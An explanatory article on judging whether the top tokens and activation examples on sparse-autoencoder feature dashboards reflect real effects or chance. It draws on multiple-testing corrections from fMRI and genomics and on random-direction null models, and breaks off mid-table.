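# Telling real token effects from noise in interpretability dashboards

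## What a feature dashboard shows and where chance enters

An interpretability dashboard is a one-page summary of a single internal feature of a language model. It lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the feature makes more or less likely, and below them the passages of text on which the feature is most active. Researchers read it to work out what the feature responds to and what it does. The format comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that published such a page for every feature extracted from a very small model. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source tool that Decode Research released in 2024, produces similar pages for other models. Many of these pages are on Neuronpedia, a public website whose search covers 50 million features and other vectors.

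In a collection of that size, some pages will look meaningful by chance. Ten related words at the top of a list may reflect something the model learned, or they may be the kind of coincidence that turns up somewhere among millions of lists. Telling the two apart takes some statistics and a clear idea of what each part of the page measures.

### From tokens to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is still a standard subject of interpretability research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents its internal state at each position in the text as a vector of 768 numbers, which twelve layers in turn read and add to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each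 token a score, called its logit. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher its probability.

The individual units inside a model are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition: a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction (a particular combination of neurons) and only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Given an internal state **x**, it first computes an activation for each feature *i*:

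*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU( W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e )ᵢ

W_e is a matrix of learned weights, **b**_d and **b**_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The SAE then rebuilds the internal state from the active features:

**x** ≈ **b**_d + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

The vector **d**ᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt state plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. Training doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes, so Bricken and colleagues could treat sensible top tokens as a check on a feature.

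Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained SAEs of this kind on 300 million tokens of web text. Each has 32 × 768 = 24,576 features. The layer 8 SAE has about 65 features active on an average token. Its copy of the internal state captures 92.6% of the variance, and replacing the original with this copy raises the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to 3.45.

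### What the panels measure

Feature 6649 of that layer-8 SAE is a convenient specimen, because Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, picked it out as fairly typical. The top of its dashboard rests on one multiplication. If W_U is the unembedding matrix, with row **u**ₜ for token *t*, then the feature's logit weights are

**w**ᵢ = W_U **d**ᵢ,  or for a single token  *w*ᵢₜ = **u**ₜ · **d**ᵢ

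Each logit weight is the feature's direct effect on one token's logit, per unit of activation. The page lists the tokens with the ten largest and ten most negative weights as the top tokens. For feature 6649, the positive tokens have a statistics theme. The negative ones have no clear theme, which Bloom and Lin say is common.

For another feature in the same SAE, number 15929, Neuronpedia lists "discrepancy" first at 1.45, then "similarity" at 1.40 and "resemblance" at 1.34, with "correlation" a little further down at 1.24. The negative list begins with "Edit" at −0.78 and "quer" at −0.77, and later includes "advertising" and "helicop".

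Twenty tokens are a small fraction of the 50,257 in the vocabulary, so the dashboard also has a histogram of all the logit weights. The histogram for feature 6649 is roughly bell-shaped with a few outliers, and Bloom and Lin find that the outliers in histograms like this are often related words. A few features have histograms with two humps instead, one for tokens that begin with a space or a capital letter and one for the rest. Feature 4467 is hard to interpret from the dashboard alone, but separating the tokens in its histogram by whether they begin with a space clearly shows that the feature promotes tokens that don't.

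The top tokens on these pages are the ones the feature makes more likely to come next, though people new to the pages can easily mistake them for a list of what activates the feature. For feature 6650, Neuronpedia lists "stride", "snag", "nail", "pavement" and "brakes", which seem unrelated until you put the word "hit" in front of each.

The formula also leaves something out. It treats the feature as if it wrote straight into the final scores, whereas in GPT-2 small the state that this SAE reads still has four layers to pass through, and those layers can respond to the feature in ways that no product of two fixed weights captures. Bloom and Lin warn against over-reading the direct effect for this reason. Even the direct effect can be overstated. Bricken and colleagues point out that a logit weight may be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations, or that the feature may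 be active only where other features have already made the token very unlikely. (They also had to approximate the model's final normalisation step, which is not quite linear.)

*Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the features it studied in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models act directly on the output. A list of top tokens with no common theme is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningless. For example, a feature from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B has the explanation "statistically significant results and correlations in data analysis" on Neuronpedia. Its top tokens are "chez", ".liferay" and "_clr", with values of 0.16 and below, and the most negative value is −0.15. The feature may act through later layers, or the explanation may be wrong, and the token list isn't enough to tell which.

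The next two panels come from running the model on text. A typical Neuronpedia dashboard, for an SAE with about 32,000 features, uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. (Bloom's SAE also has 24,576 features, but this is a coincidence.) Newer pages can use far more text. For one SAE on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Neuronpedia lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or 122 million tokens. The software records every feature's activation on every token. A feature's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active at all, and its activation examples are the passages with the highest activations. Feature 15929 has a density of 0.343%, or about 10,800 tokens, and the Llama feature has a density of 0.015%, or about 470 tokens.

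Showing only a feature's strongest examples makes it look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. Above an activation of 5, 98% of the tokens it fired on were Arabic, but where it was barely active, only 25% were. A dashboard showing only the top examples would have made it look like a pure Arabic detector. They therefore sampled across the whole range of activations when scoring features for interpretability. Bloom likewise cautions that dashboards built on the strongest examples can be very misleading.

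The last part of the dashboard is the written explanation. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote it from the feature's top activations. The usual input, as EleutherAI describes it, is a list of tokens with the activation beside each one. Since May 2025, one of Neuronpedia's prompts, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, has also included the top positive tokens. If the explaining model was given those tokens, agreement between its explanation and the token list is partly built in, so it is weaker confirmation. Bricken and colleagues also gave their explaining model the top ten tokens, but they tested the explanation on other tokens. They mixed 50 tokens from further down the positive ranking with 50 random ones and had Claude judge which ones fitted the explanation. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

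### Null hypothesis, p-value and effect size

A null hypothesis is the claim that the effect in question is absent, stated precisely enough that one can calculate what the data would then look like. The recipe for generating such data is the null model. To test the hypothesis, one chooses a number *T* that would be large if the effect were real, computes its observed value *t*, and asks how often the null model does at least as well:

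p = P( *T* ≥ *t* | null hypothesis )

A small p-value means the null model rarely produces a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the effect was to begin with.

Suppose a researcher lists 200 statistical terms from GPT-2's vocabulary, then opens the page for feature 6649 and finds two of them among the top ten positive tokens. Under a null model that fills the ten places at random, the expected number is 10 × 200 / 50,257, or 0.04, and the chance of two or more is about 0.07%. This result could mislead for two reasons. First, the researcher may have chosen the theme after reading the ten tokens, which would make the test unfair because a great many lists fit some theme. Second, the null model may be too easy to beat. Tokens with related meanings or spellings tend to have similar rows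 in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that promotes one tends to promote the others. Feature 15929, for example, has both "similarity" and "similarities" in its top ten, and both "discrepancy" and "discrepancies". An arbitrary direction could also produce such pairs, but a null model that picks tokens independently almost never would.

Effect size is a separate matter, and for a single token its natural measure is the logit weight times the activation. At an activation of 1, a logit weight of 1.45 multiplies the odds of "discrepancy" against a token with weight zero by e^1.45, or about 4.3, before any rescaling by the model's final normalisation. Raw logit weights do not compare well across models because they depend on the lengths of the vectors involved, so the Llama feature's weight of 0.16 is not necessarily nine times weaker than 1.45. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation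 of its feature's histogram makes the weights easier to compare.

When the vocabulary is large, a very small effect can have a very small p-value. Bloom and Lin count 33,135 GPT-2 tokens that start with a space, which leaves 17,122 that do not. If the average logit weights of these two groups differed by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the difference would be invisible in the histogram, but a standard test that treats tokens as independent would give a p-value of about one in ten million.

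Dashboards draw on so many logit weights that some can look impressive by chance. One layer-8 SAE has 24,576 × 50,257 of them, about 1.2 billion, so an event with a probability of one in a million per weight should occur around 1,200 times. Researchers in genomics and brain imaging ran into this problem long ago and have corrections for it.

### Two kinds of chance

The activation examples are subject to ordinary sampling error, since a different sample of text would have given other passages and a slightly different density. If the Llama feature's 470 or so firings were independent, the count would vary by about 22 from sample to sample, which puts the density at 0.015% give or take 0.0007 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because a feature that fires once in a passage about regression results will probably fire again a few words later. More text reduces this error. The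 top examples are less stable than the density because they depend on a handful of extreme passages, and a sample of 3 million tokens may miss a rare use of the feature entirely.

Logit weights, by contrast, are products of fixed numbers. Repeating the multiplication for feature 6649 gives the same list every time, and more text would not change it. Whether the top tokens could have come about by chance therefore depends on what could have been different. One could replace the decoder direction with a random vector, shuffle the logit weights among the tokens, or retrain the model from a different random start. These are different null models or sources of variation, and the same ten tokens can be surprising under one and unremarkable under another.

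Retraining is the most literal of them, and Bricken and colleagues did it with two one-layer models that differed in their random seed. For the Arabic feature and its closest counterpart in the second model, the activations correlated at 0.91, but the logit weights correlated at only 0.23. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, while the weights on the rest of the vocabulary had little relation between the two. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to interference, in which many features share a small space and so each one slightly affects the logits of unrelated tokens. A more extreme pair of features fired on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, inside citations. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Only one token, the full stop that follows the abbreviation, had a high weight in both models.

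A reasonable first guess is to read 6649 the same way, with the bell as interference and the statistical words on the right as the real effect, though a one-layer model is the easiest case for this reading because its features have no later layers to work through. Retraining much bigger models also takes a lot of compute, so most checks on top tokens use random directions or shuffled labels instead.

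## Corrections for many tests, from genomics and brain imaging

Random directions and shuffled labels can give a p-value for one token or one feature, but a researcher who browses dashboards is in effect running thousands of tests. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, has the same problem. A scan divides the head into small blocks called voxels, typically about 130,000, and the standard analysis tests each one separately for a response to what the person in the scanner is doing.

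### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon to show what happens when researchers run many tests without correcting for them. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Each photo stayed up for ten seconds, followed by twelve seconds of rest. They then compared each voxel's signal during photos with its signal during rest, and counted a voxel as active if it had p < 0.001 and belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels.

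Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the p < 0.001 threshold, and several of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. That many tests should produce about eight false positives on average. The standard processing blurs neighbouring voxels together, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies a lot from scan to scan, which makes 16 less surprising. The clumping also means that requiring a minimum cluster size gives little protection against false positives.

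Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis twice, once controlling the family-wise error rate and once controlling the false discovery rate. No voxel was significant after either correction at 5%, or even at 25%. Every major fMRI package already included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the 2010 journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used a correction, but only 9 of 42 at a conference poster session did. A survey of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 41% used no formal correction.

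People often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame this on the study's only picture, which shows the active voxels before correction. The result after correction appears only in the text. The original data are lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon, using a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before correction and none after. They warn that a noise cluster can sometimes survive correction, and recommend showing the values below the threshold, faded, so that readers can see whether a cluster stands out from its surroundings. A top-ten token list, like the salmon picture, hides everything below its cutoff, so it omits the eleventh token just as it omits a token with no weight. A dashboard's histogram shows some of what the list leaves out.

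*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) already makes the comparison with AI, and the corrections apply to interpretability with little change.

### Bonferroni

If *m* tests are independent and each has a false-positive rate of α, the family-wise error rate is

1 − (1 − α)^*m*

For 1,000 tests at α = 0.05, this is 1 for all practical purposes, and the expected number of false positives is 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that a result counts only if p ≤ α/*m*. The proof takes one line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

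P(at least one false positive) ≤ *m* × α/*m* = α

This holds whether or not the tests are independent. For the salmon, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 8,064, or about 6 in a million. It is about 1 in a million for the 50,257 logit weights of one GPT-2 feature, and about 4 in 100 billion for all 1.2 billion logit weights in a layer-8 SAE.

Which of these numbers is right depends on what the researcher searched. A researcher who decided in advance to look at feature 6649, and opened only that page, ran 50,257 tests. If they instead scrolled through pages until one looked interesting, they have to count the tests on every page they saw, even if they report only one page. Papers rarely give enough detail for readers to tell how many pages were searched.

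Bonferroni misses real effects, especially when the tests are correlated. If 1,000 tests were exact copies of one another, the family-wise error rate would be 5% without any correction, but Bonferroni would still divide the threshold by 1,000. Neighbouring voxels are not exact copies, but they are similar enough that Bennett and colleagues consider Bonferroni too conservative for most fMRI data.

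### Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who wants a list of promising features to follow up may not mind a few false ones. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. To hold this share at *q*, the procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at or below *q* × *k*/*m*. It then declares the first *k* results positive.

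Suppose a researcher tests ten features for a preference for statistical terms, sets *q* at 0.05, and gets these (invented) p-values:

| Rank *k* | p-value | Limit, 0.05 × *k*/10 | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0085 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.0390 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.0870 | 0.035 | no |
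| 8 | 0.2600 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.5100 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.7800 | 0.050 | no |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure declares the first five features positive. These include the fourth, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.005 for every test, would keep two features, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would keep six.

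The 5% is an average over many uses of the procedure, so any particular list of five may contain no false positives, or three. When no effect is real, every discovery is false, so the false share is 100% whenever the procedure makes a discovery. Keeping the average at 5% then requires making a discovery at most 5% of the time, which is what family-wise control does. This is why the more lenient method gave the same result as family-wise control on the salmon data.

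Whether a feature passes Benjamini-Hochberg also depends on the other features tested with it. The sixth feature in the table, with a p-value of 0.039, fails. If the researcher added ten more features with p-values near zero, it would rank 16th of 20, its limit would rise to 0.040, and it would pass. Adding obvious positives to a set of tests therefore makes it easier for doubtful ones to pass, so the set should be chosen before the results are in.

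Benjamini and Hochberg originally proved their procedure for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that it also works under a form of positive dependence, roughly where a high value on one test makes high values on the others more likely. They also gave a version that works under any dependence by dividing *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For ten tests the divisor is about 2.9, and only two features in the table remain significant. For 50,257 tokens it is about 11.4.

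Among logit weights, pairs such as "similarity" and "similarities" have the harmless kind of dependence, but tokens whose unembedding rows point in opposite directions push each other down. A cautious researcher would use the stricter version for them, or a method that takes the dependence from the data. (Knockoffs, another way of controlling the false discovery rate, compare each variable with a synthetic decoy.)

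### P-values from random draws

Both corrections need p-values that are accurate when very small, and a null model made of random draws can only supply these if there are enough draws. Let *B* be the number of draws, and *b* the number that give a result at least as large as the real one. The obvious estimate of the p-value is *b*/*B*, but this can be zero. The correct formula is

p = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

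If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real result is one more draw from the null model, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 values. The chance that at most *b* of the others equal or exceed it is (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1). The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), however strong the effect.

The difference between the two formulas is usually trivial for a single test, but it can matter when there are many. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give a genomics example in which a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and no gene has a real effect. By chance, about 30 genes will have a test statistic more extreme than those from all 1,000 of their permutations, and *b*/*B* gives each of them a p-value of zero. No correction can remove these genes, because zero is below every threshold. Phipson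 and Smyth found this error in many published genomic analyses and software packages.

Some dashboard tests need many random draws because *B* draws can't give a p-value below 1/(*B* + 1). For a single token to pass Bonferroni across the vocabulary, this floor has to be no more than 0.05/50,257, which takes about a million draws. Benjamini-Hochberg needs fewer if there are many real effects. With 100 positives among 24,576 features, the p-value limit at rank 100 is about 0.0002, so 5,000 draws are enough.

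Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided the neurons of image classifiers into groups and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. With 19 comparisons, a group's p-value cannot be lower than 1/20, so no group could have passed a correction for multiple tests by itself. They therefore combined the ranks of all the groups in each network into one p-value and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the network p-values. They could then report that unusually many groups mattered to a network's performance, but could not show that any particular group did.

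More computing doesn't always help either. If a researcher compares five deceptive passages with five honest ones, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't go below 1/252, or about 0.004.

### Permutation with the maximum statistic

There is a way to correct for many tests with only a thousand or so shuffles, and it takes the dependence between the tests into account automatically. Suppose a researcher has 200 passages, half labelled deceptive and half honest, and wants to know which of 24,576 features are more active on the deceptive ones. The procedure goes as follows:

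1. For each feature, compute a statistic that measures the difference between the two groups, such as a *t* statistic.
2. Shuffle the 200 labels, recompute the statistic for every feature using the same shuffled labels, and write down only the largest value.
3. Repeat this 999 times, which gives 999 maxima, and add the maximum from the real labels.
4. For each feature, the corrected p-value is the share of the 1,000 maxima that are at least as large as its real statistic.

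The method uses the maximum because a family-wise error happens exactly when the largest null statistic crosses the threshold. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that with any other reference distribution, some other test could have had an even larger value. By the rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, the threshold for 1,000 maxima and a 5% error rate is the 51st largest maximum, and a feature has to exceed it. With 1,000 maxima, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.001, regardless of the number of features.

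Shuffling accounts for dependence between tests because each shuffle applies to all of them together. In imaging, *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes permuting complete images. Two features that tend to fire on the same passages still do so after the labels have moved, and the maxima reflect this. If all 24,576 features were copies of one, the maxima would be no larger than the values for a single feature, and the corrected threshold would be the same as for a single test.

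Westfall and Young showed in 1993 why the method can also support claims about individual results. In multiple testing, a researcher can reject one hypothesis if every joint test that includes it is significant. Four tests require eight joint tests for each hypothesis, and thousands of tests require far too many to run. But a statistic that exceeds the maxima over all the tests also exceeds the maxima over any subset of them, so a single comparison can replace all the joint tests.

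Holmes and colleagues brought permutation testing with the maximum statistic to brain imaging in 1996, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) explained it for a wider audience. The method needs few assumptions, but the one about shuffling is easy to get wrong. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) calls this assumption exchangeability: under the null hypothesis, rearranging the data must leave their joint distribution unchanged. Passages from unrelated documents usually satisfy this, but tokens within a passage don't. Shuffling labels token by token would treat 128 related tokens as 128 separate pieces of evidence, so the researcher has to shuffle whole passages, keeping each one's tokens together.

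The statistic should also have about the same null distribution for every test, which is why step 1 uses a *t* statistic. With raw differences in activation, the features with the most variable activations would produce nearly all the maxima, and a real effect in a less variable feature would probably be missed.

Shuffling a feature's logit weights among the tokens breaks the dependence between tokens, while replacing the decoder direction with a random vector keeps it, because the unembedding matrix stays the same. Gene set enrichment, which tests whole groups of genes, involves the same choice between breaking the dependence and keeping it.

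### When the null model has the wrong correlations

Many fMRI studies test clusters of voxels because a weak effect spread over a region is easier to detect that way. The analysis keeps the voxels that pass a first threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and tests whether each cluster is larger than chance would produce. The cluster size expected by chance depends on how strongly the noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated. Two widely used packages, SPM and FSL, calculated it with a formula that assumed that this correlation falls with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve and that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain.

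Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, measured how often standard analyses find effects that aren't there. They took scans of 396 healthy people who had been given no task, made up a timetable of tasks, and ran the analyses on random groups of 20 or 40 people, so any significant result had to be false. Across 1.9 million analyses, the false-positive rate for clusters reached 60% when it should have been 5%. The rate was highest with a lenient first threshold of p = 0.01 and much lower with 0.001. A popular rule of thumb, p < 0.001 plus a minimum of ten voxels, gave at least one false cluster 50% to 90% of the time with all but one of the software tools. Tests of single voxels had a false-positive rate of 5% or less.

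The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended this to 3 million analyses and identified the shape of the correlation as the main cause. Real noise stays correlated over longer distances than the formula assumed, so chance produces bigger clusters. Permutation doesn't use the formula, and its false positive rate was close to 5% in most settings. The exceptions were tests of a single group. These have no labels to shuffle, so the method randomly flips the signs of the data instead, which assumes symmetric noise. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) traced much of that problem to artefacts from sources such as breathing and heartbeat, and reduced the rate to 5% by cleaning the data and using two-sided tests.

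A reply, *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the formula fails only at low first thresholds, where its approximations were never meant to hold. That is a fair defence of the theory but a weaker one of the practice, since many researchers used those thresholds. Eklund and colleagues also found error rates somewhat above 5% at the stricter threshold. The problem was smaller than the headlines suggested. Eklund and colleagues corrected the 2016 paper, which had seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 studies. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols roughly estimates that about 3,500 papers used the problematic threshold, while some 13,000 had no correction for multiple tests at all. He adds that strong effects would probably survive a better test.

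A group of related words in a top-ten list resembles a cluster of voxels, and a null model that understates the correlation between tokens will lead to too many themes being found. Researchers can apply Eklund and colleagues' check directly by running the whole analysis, including the step where someone names the theme, on input known to contain no effect and counting how often they still find one.

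### Circular analysis

Even a valid correction doesn't measure the size of an effect, and estimates of that size are often wrong because the same data were used to find the effect and to measure it. In 2009 Vul and colleagues, and separately Kriegeskorte and colleagues, criticised imaging studies that selected voxels because they showed a strong effect and then measured the effect in those same voxels.

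If we test 10,000 voxels of pure noise in 20 people and keep those whose activity correlates with a personality score at p < 0.001, about ten will pass. With 20 people, a correlation has to be above 0.64 to pass, so all ten will show a strong correlation although the true value is zero. A stricter threshold lets through fewer voxels, but the ones that pass show even larger correlations. Real effects also tend to be overestimated, because a voxel is more likely to pass when noise has raised its measured correlation.

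The remedy is to select on one set of data and measure on another. Bennett and colleagues point out that the selection step can then use a fairly lenient threshold, because the measurement step is an independent test. This is easy with activations, since a researcher can choose features on half of the passages and report the effect on the other half. It is harder with logit weights because there is only one set of them, and testing a theme on the same ten tokens that suggested it is circular. Bricken and colleagues' test on tokens from further down the ranking is much better than reusing the top ten, though a held-out "similarities" barely tests a theme that came from "similarity".

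## How large the top token effects would be by chance

Every feature has a top 20 tokens, and the largest of 50,257 numbers will be well above the average even if the numbers are pure noise. To judge a list of top tokens, we therefore need to know how extreme its values would be by chance. This matters when researchers use the list to interpret a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), for example, treats a feature's top 20 tokens as a "faithful explanation" of its role.

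### If the weights were independent

The simplest null model takes a feature's logit weights, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and treats the results as 50,257 independent draws from a normal distribution. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that one draw falls below *z*. The largest draw is below *z* only if all of them are, so

P(largest < *z*) = Φ(*z*)^50,257

This equals one half at *z* = 4.19. A typical feature with no real effect on any token would therefore have a top token about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and for nine in ten such features the top token would be between 3.85 and 4.75 standard deviations above it. The expected number of tokens above *z* is 50,257 × (1 − Φ(*z*)), which is about ten at *z* = 3.55, so the tenth token would be roughly 3.55 standard deviations above the mean. The top ten tokens of every such feature would therefore look significant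 to a reader who uses a threshold of two standard deviations.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Expected tokens for one feature | Expected tokens across 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 1.7 million |
| 3.5 | 12 | 290,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 39,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.17 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 350 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 1.2 |

Bonferroni at 5% puts the threshold for one feature's positive tokens at about 4.75. Correcting for every feature in a layer-8 SAE raises it to about 6.5. (Counting the negative tokens as well raises the two thresholds to 4.9 and 6.6.)

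The token lists don't give the standard deviation, but comparing their two ends gives a rough estimate. Feature 15929, which gives "discrepancy" a weight of 1.45, has a most negative weight of −0.78. If the negative end is noise and the weights centre on zero, −0.78 is about 4.2 standard deviations below zero, so one standard deviation is about 0.19. "Discrepancy" would then be at 7.8 standard deviations and "correlation" at 6.7, both above even the strictest threshold. The Llama feature with the explanation about statistical significance has weights ranging from −0.15 to 0.16, which is what noise would produce.

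### What a random direction does to the list

Logit weights aren't independent draws, though, because all 50,257 of them depend on the same 768 numbers in the decoder direction. Suppose those numbers are themselves independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, so that the direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Each logit weight is then still normal, but

standard deviation of *w*ₜ = σ |**u**ₜ|

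correlation of *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ = **u**ₛ · **u**ₜ / ( |**u**ₛ| |**u**ₜ| )

where |**u**ₜ| is the length of token *t*'s unembedding row. The second expression is the cosine similarity of the two rows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Tokens with similar rows get similar weights from any direction at all, including a meaningless one.

This makes themes much more common. If two spellings of a word have rows with a cosine similarity of 0.7, and a random direction puts one of them at 4.2 standard deviations, the other has about a 20% chance of passing 3.55 and joining it in the top ten. The chance would be 0.02% if the weights were independent. Weaker similarity also matters when many tokens share it. In a family of 100 tokens with cosine similarities of 0.3, if one member is at 4.2, an average of 0.8 others would also reach the top ten. The expected number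 of tokens above any threshold stays the same, so Bonferroni remains valid for single tokens. But the extreme tokens more often come in related groups, which people look for in a dashboard.

Unequal row lengths give the histogram for a random direction heavier tails than a normal distribution. If 10% of tokens had rows twice as long as the rest, their weights would vary twice as much, and the histogram would be a mixture of a narrow bell and a wide one. The top token would typically be at 6.4 standard deviations instead of 4.2, and about 17 tokens would pass the 4.75 threshold by chance, nearly all of them from the 10% with long rows. In a real SAE, one symptom would be the same few tokens appearing at the top or bottom of many dashboard pages.

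Dividing each weight by the length of its token's row removes the problem, and dividing by the length of the decoder direction as well gives a cosine similarity. These rescaled weights are better for judging whether a feature's top tokens are surprising. But a longer row does increase the feature's effect on a token, so the raw weights are the right ones for measuring what the feature does to the output.

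The cosine between a random direction in 768 dimensions and any fixed vector has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, so the thresholds of 4.75 and 6.5 standard deviations correspond to cosines of about 0.17 and 0.23. Some features have much higher cosines. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each feature's decoder direction with the embedding (the model's input vector) of the token that activates the feature most. The average cosine was 0.674 for features that respond to a single token and 0.392 for features with several unrelated meanings. In 768 dimensions, these would be nearly 19 and about 11 standard deviations. They need no correction for a search over the vocabulary, because the token was chosen by activation rather than by cosine.

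The second number is a reason to doubt the baseline. If decoder directions and embeddings both lean towards some common direction, even a mismatched feature and token will have a higher cosine than two random directions would. Pairing each feature with another feature's token would show how much of the 0.392 comes from this shared direction.

### Isotropic and covariance-matched directions

A random direction that is equally likely to point anywhere is called isotropic. A model's internal states are nothing like that. They vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and an SAE trained to rebuild them will mostly learn directions of the first kind. A covariance-matched random direction imitates this. If **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the model's real internal states, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, one draws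 an isotropic vector **z** and uses

**d** = **Σ**^½ **z**

The covariance between two tokens' logit weights is then **u**ₛᵀ **Σ** **u**ₜ, so the weights rise together if the tokens' rows are similar in the directions the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that the choice of baseline can matter. They added different kinds of vectors to GPT-2 small's internal state at layer 6, over about 2 million tokens of web text, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Covariance-matched vectors, each the difference between two random states drawn with the mean and covariance of real ones, changed the probabilities more than isotropic vectors of the same length did.

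Features from every SAE in the comparison had larger effects on average than isotropic directions. Compared with covariance-matched directions, features from some SAEs had larger effects and features from others had smaller ones, with the larger effects coming from SAEs that have fewer features active at a time. Earlier work had found that replacing the model's internal state with an SAE's reconstruction of it seemed to change the model's predictions far more than an equally large random error should, which people in the field had called pathological. When the random errors were covariance-matched, the difference mostly disappeared at layer 6, although results varied at other layers.

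Lee and Heimersheim measured the total change in the output and did not look at which tokens changed, so their results don't carry over directly to top tokens. The reason for expecting a harder test does carry over. If internal states are sums of feature directions, then the difference between two states is

**x**₁ − **x**₂ ≈ Σᵢ ( *f*ᵢ(**x**₁) − *f*ᵢ(**x**₂) ) **d**ᵢ

which is a mixture of real features. A covariance-matched direction only approximates such a mixture, but some of the tokens it promotes are likely to be ones that real features promote, and they may well have a theme. A feature whose list is more coherent than those of isotropic directions might owe this entirely to lying in the busy part of the space. Beating the covariance-matched baseline rules that out. Failing to beat it is harder to interpret, because a perfectly real feature can lose to a mixture that contains other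 real features.

### What people have found in random lists

In an informal check on GPT-2-large, the ten tokens closest to a random isotropic vector, by cosine similarity, were usually a jumble. Perhaps 20% of the time, many of the ten had something in common, and in one case they were third-person singular present-tense verbs. The 20% is an impression, as there was no written rule for what counts as having something in common. If the same rate held for the layer-8 SAE, replacing its 24,576 features with random directions would leave about 4,900 pages with an apparent theme.

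Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) made a more careful comparison in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They studied value vectors, the directions that individual neurons in a model's feed-forward layers write into its internal state. For each of 120 value vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text, graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens and described any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens. They did the same for ten random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the real vectors' mean and standard deviation.

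| Share of top-30 tokens that fit a pattern | Value vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
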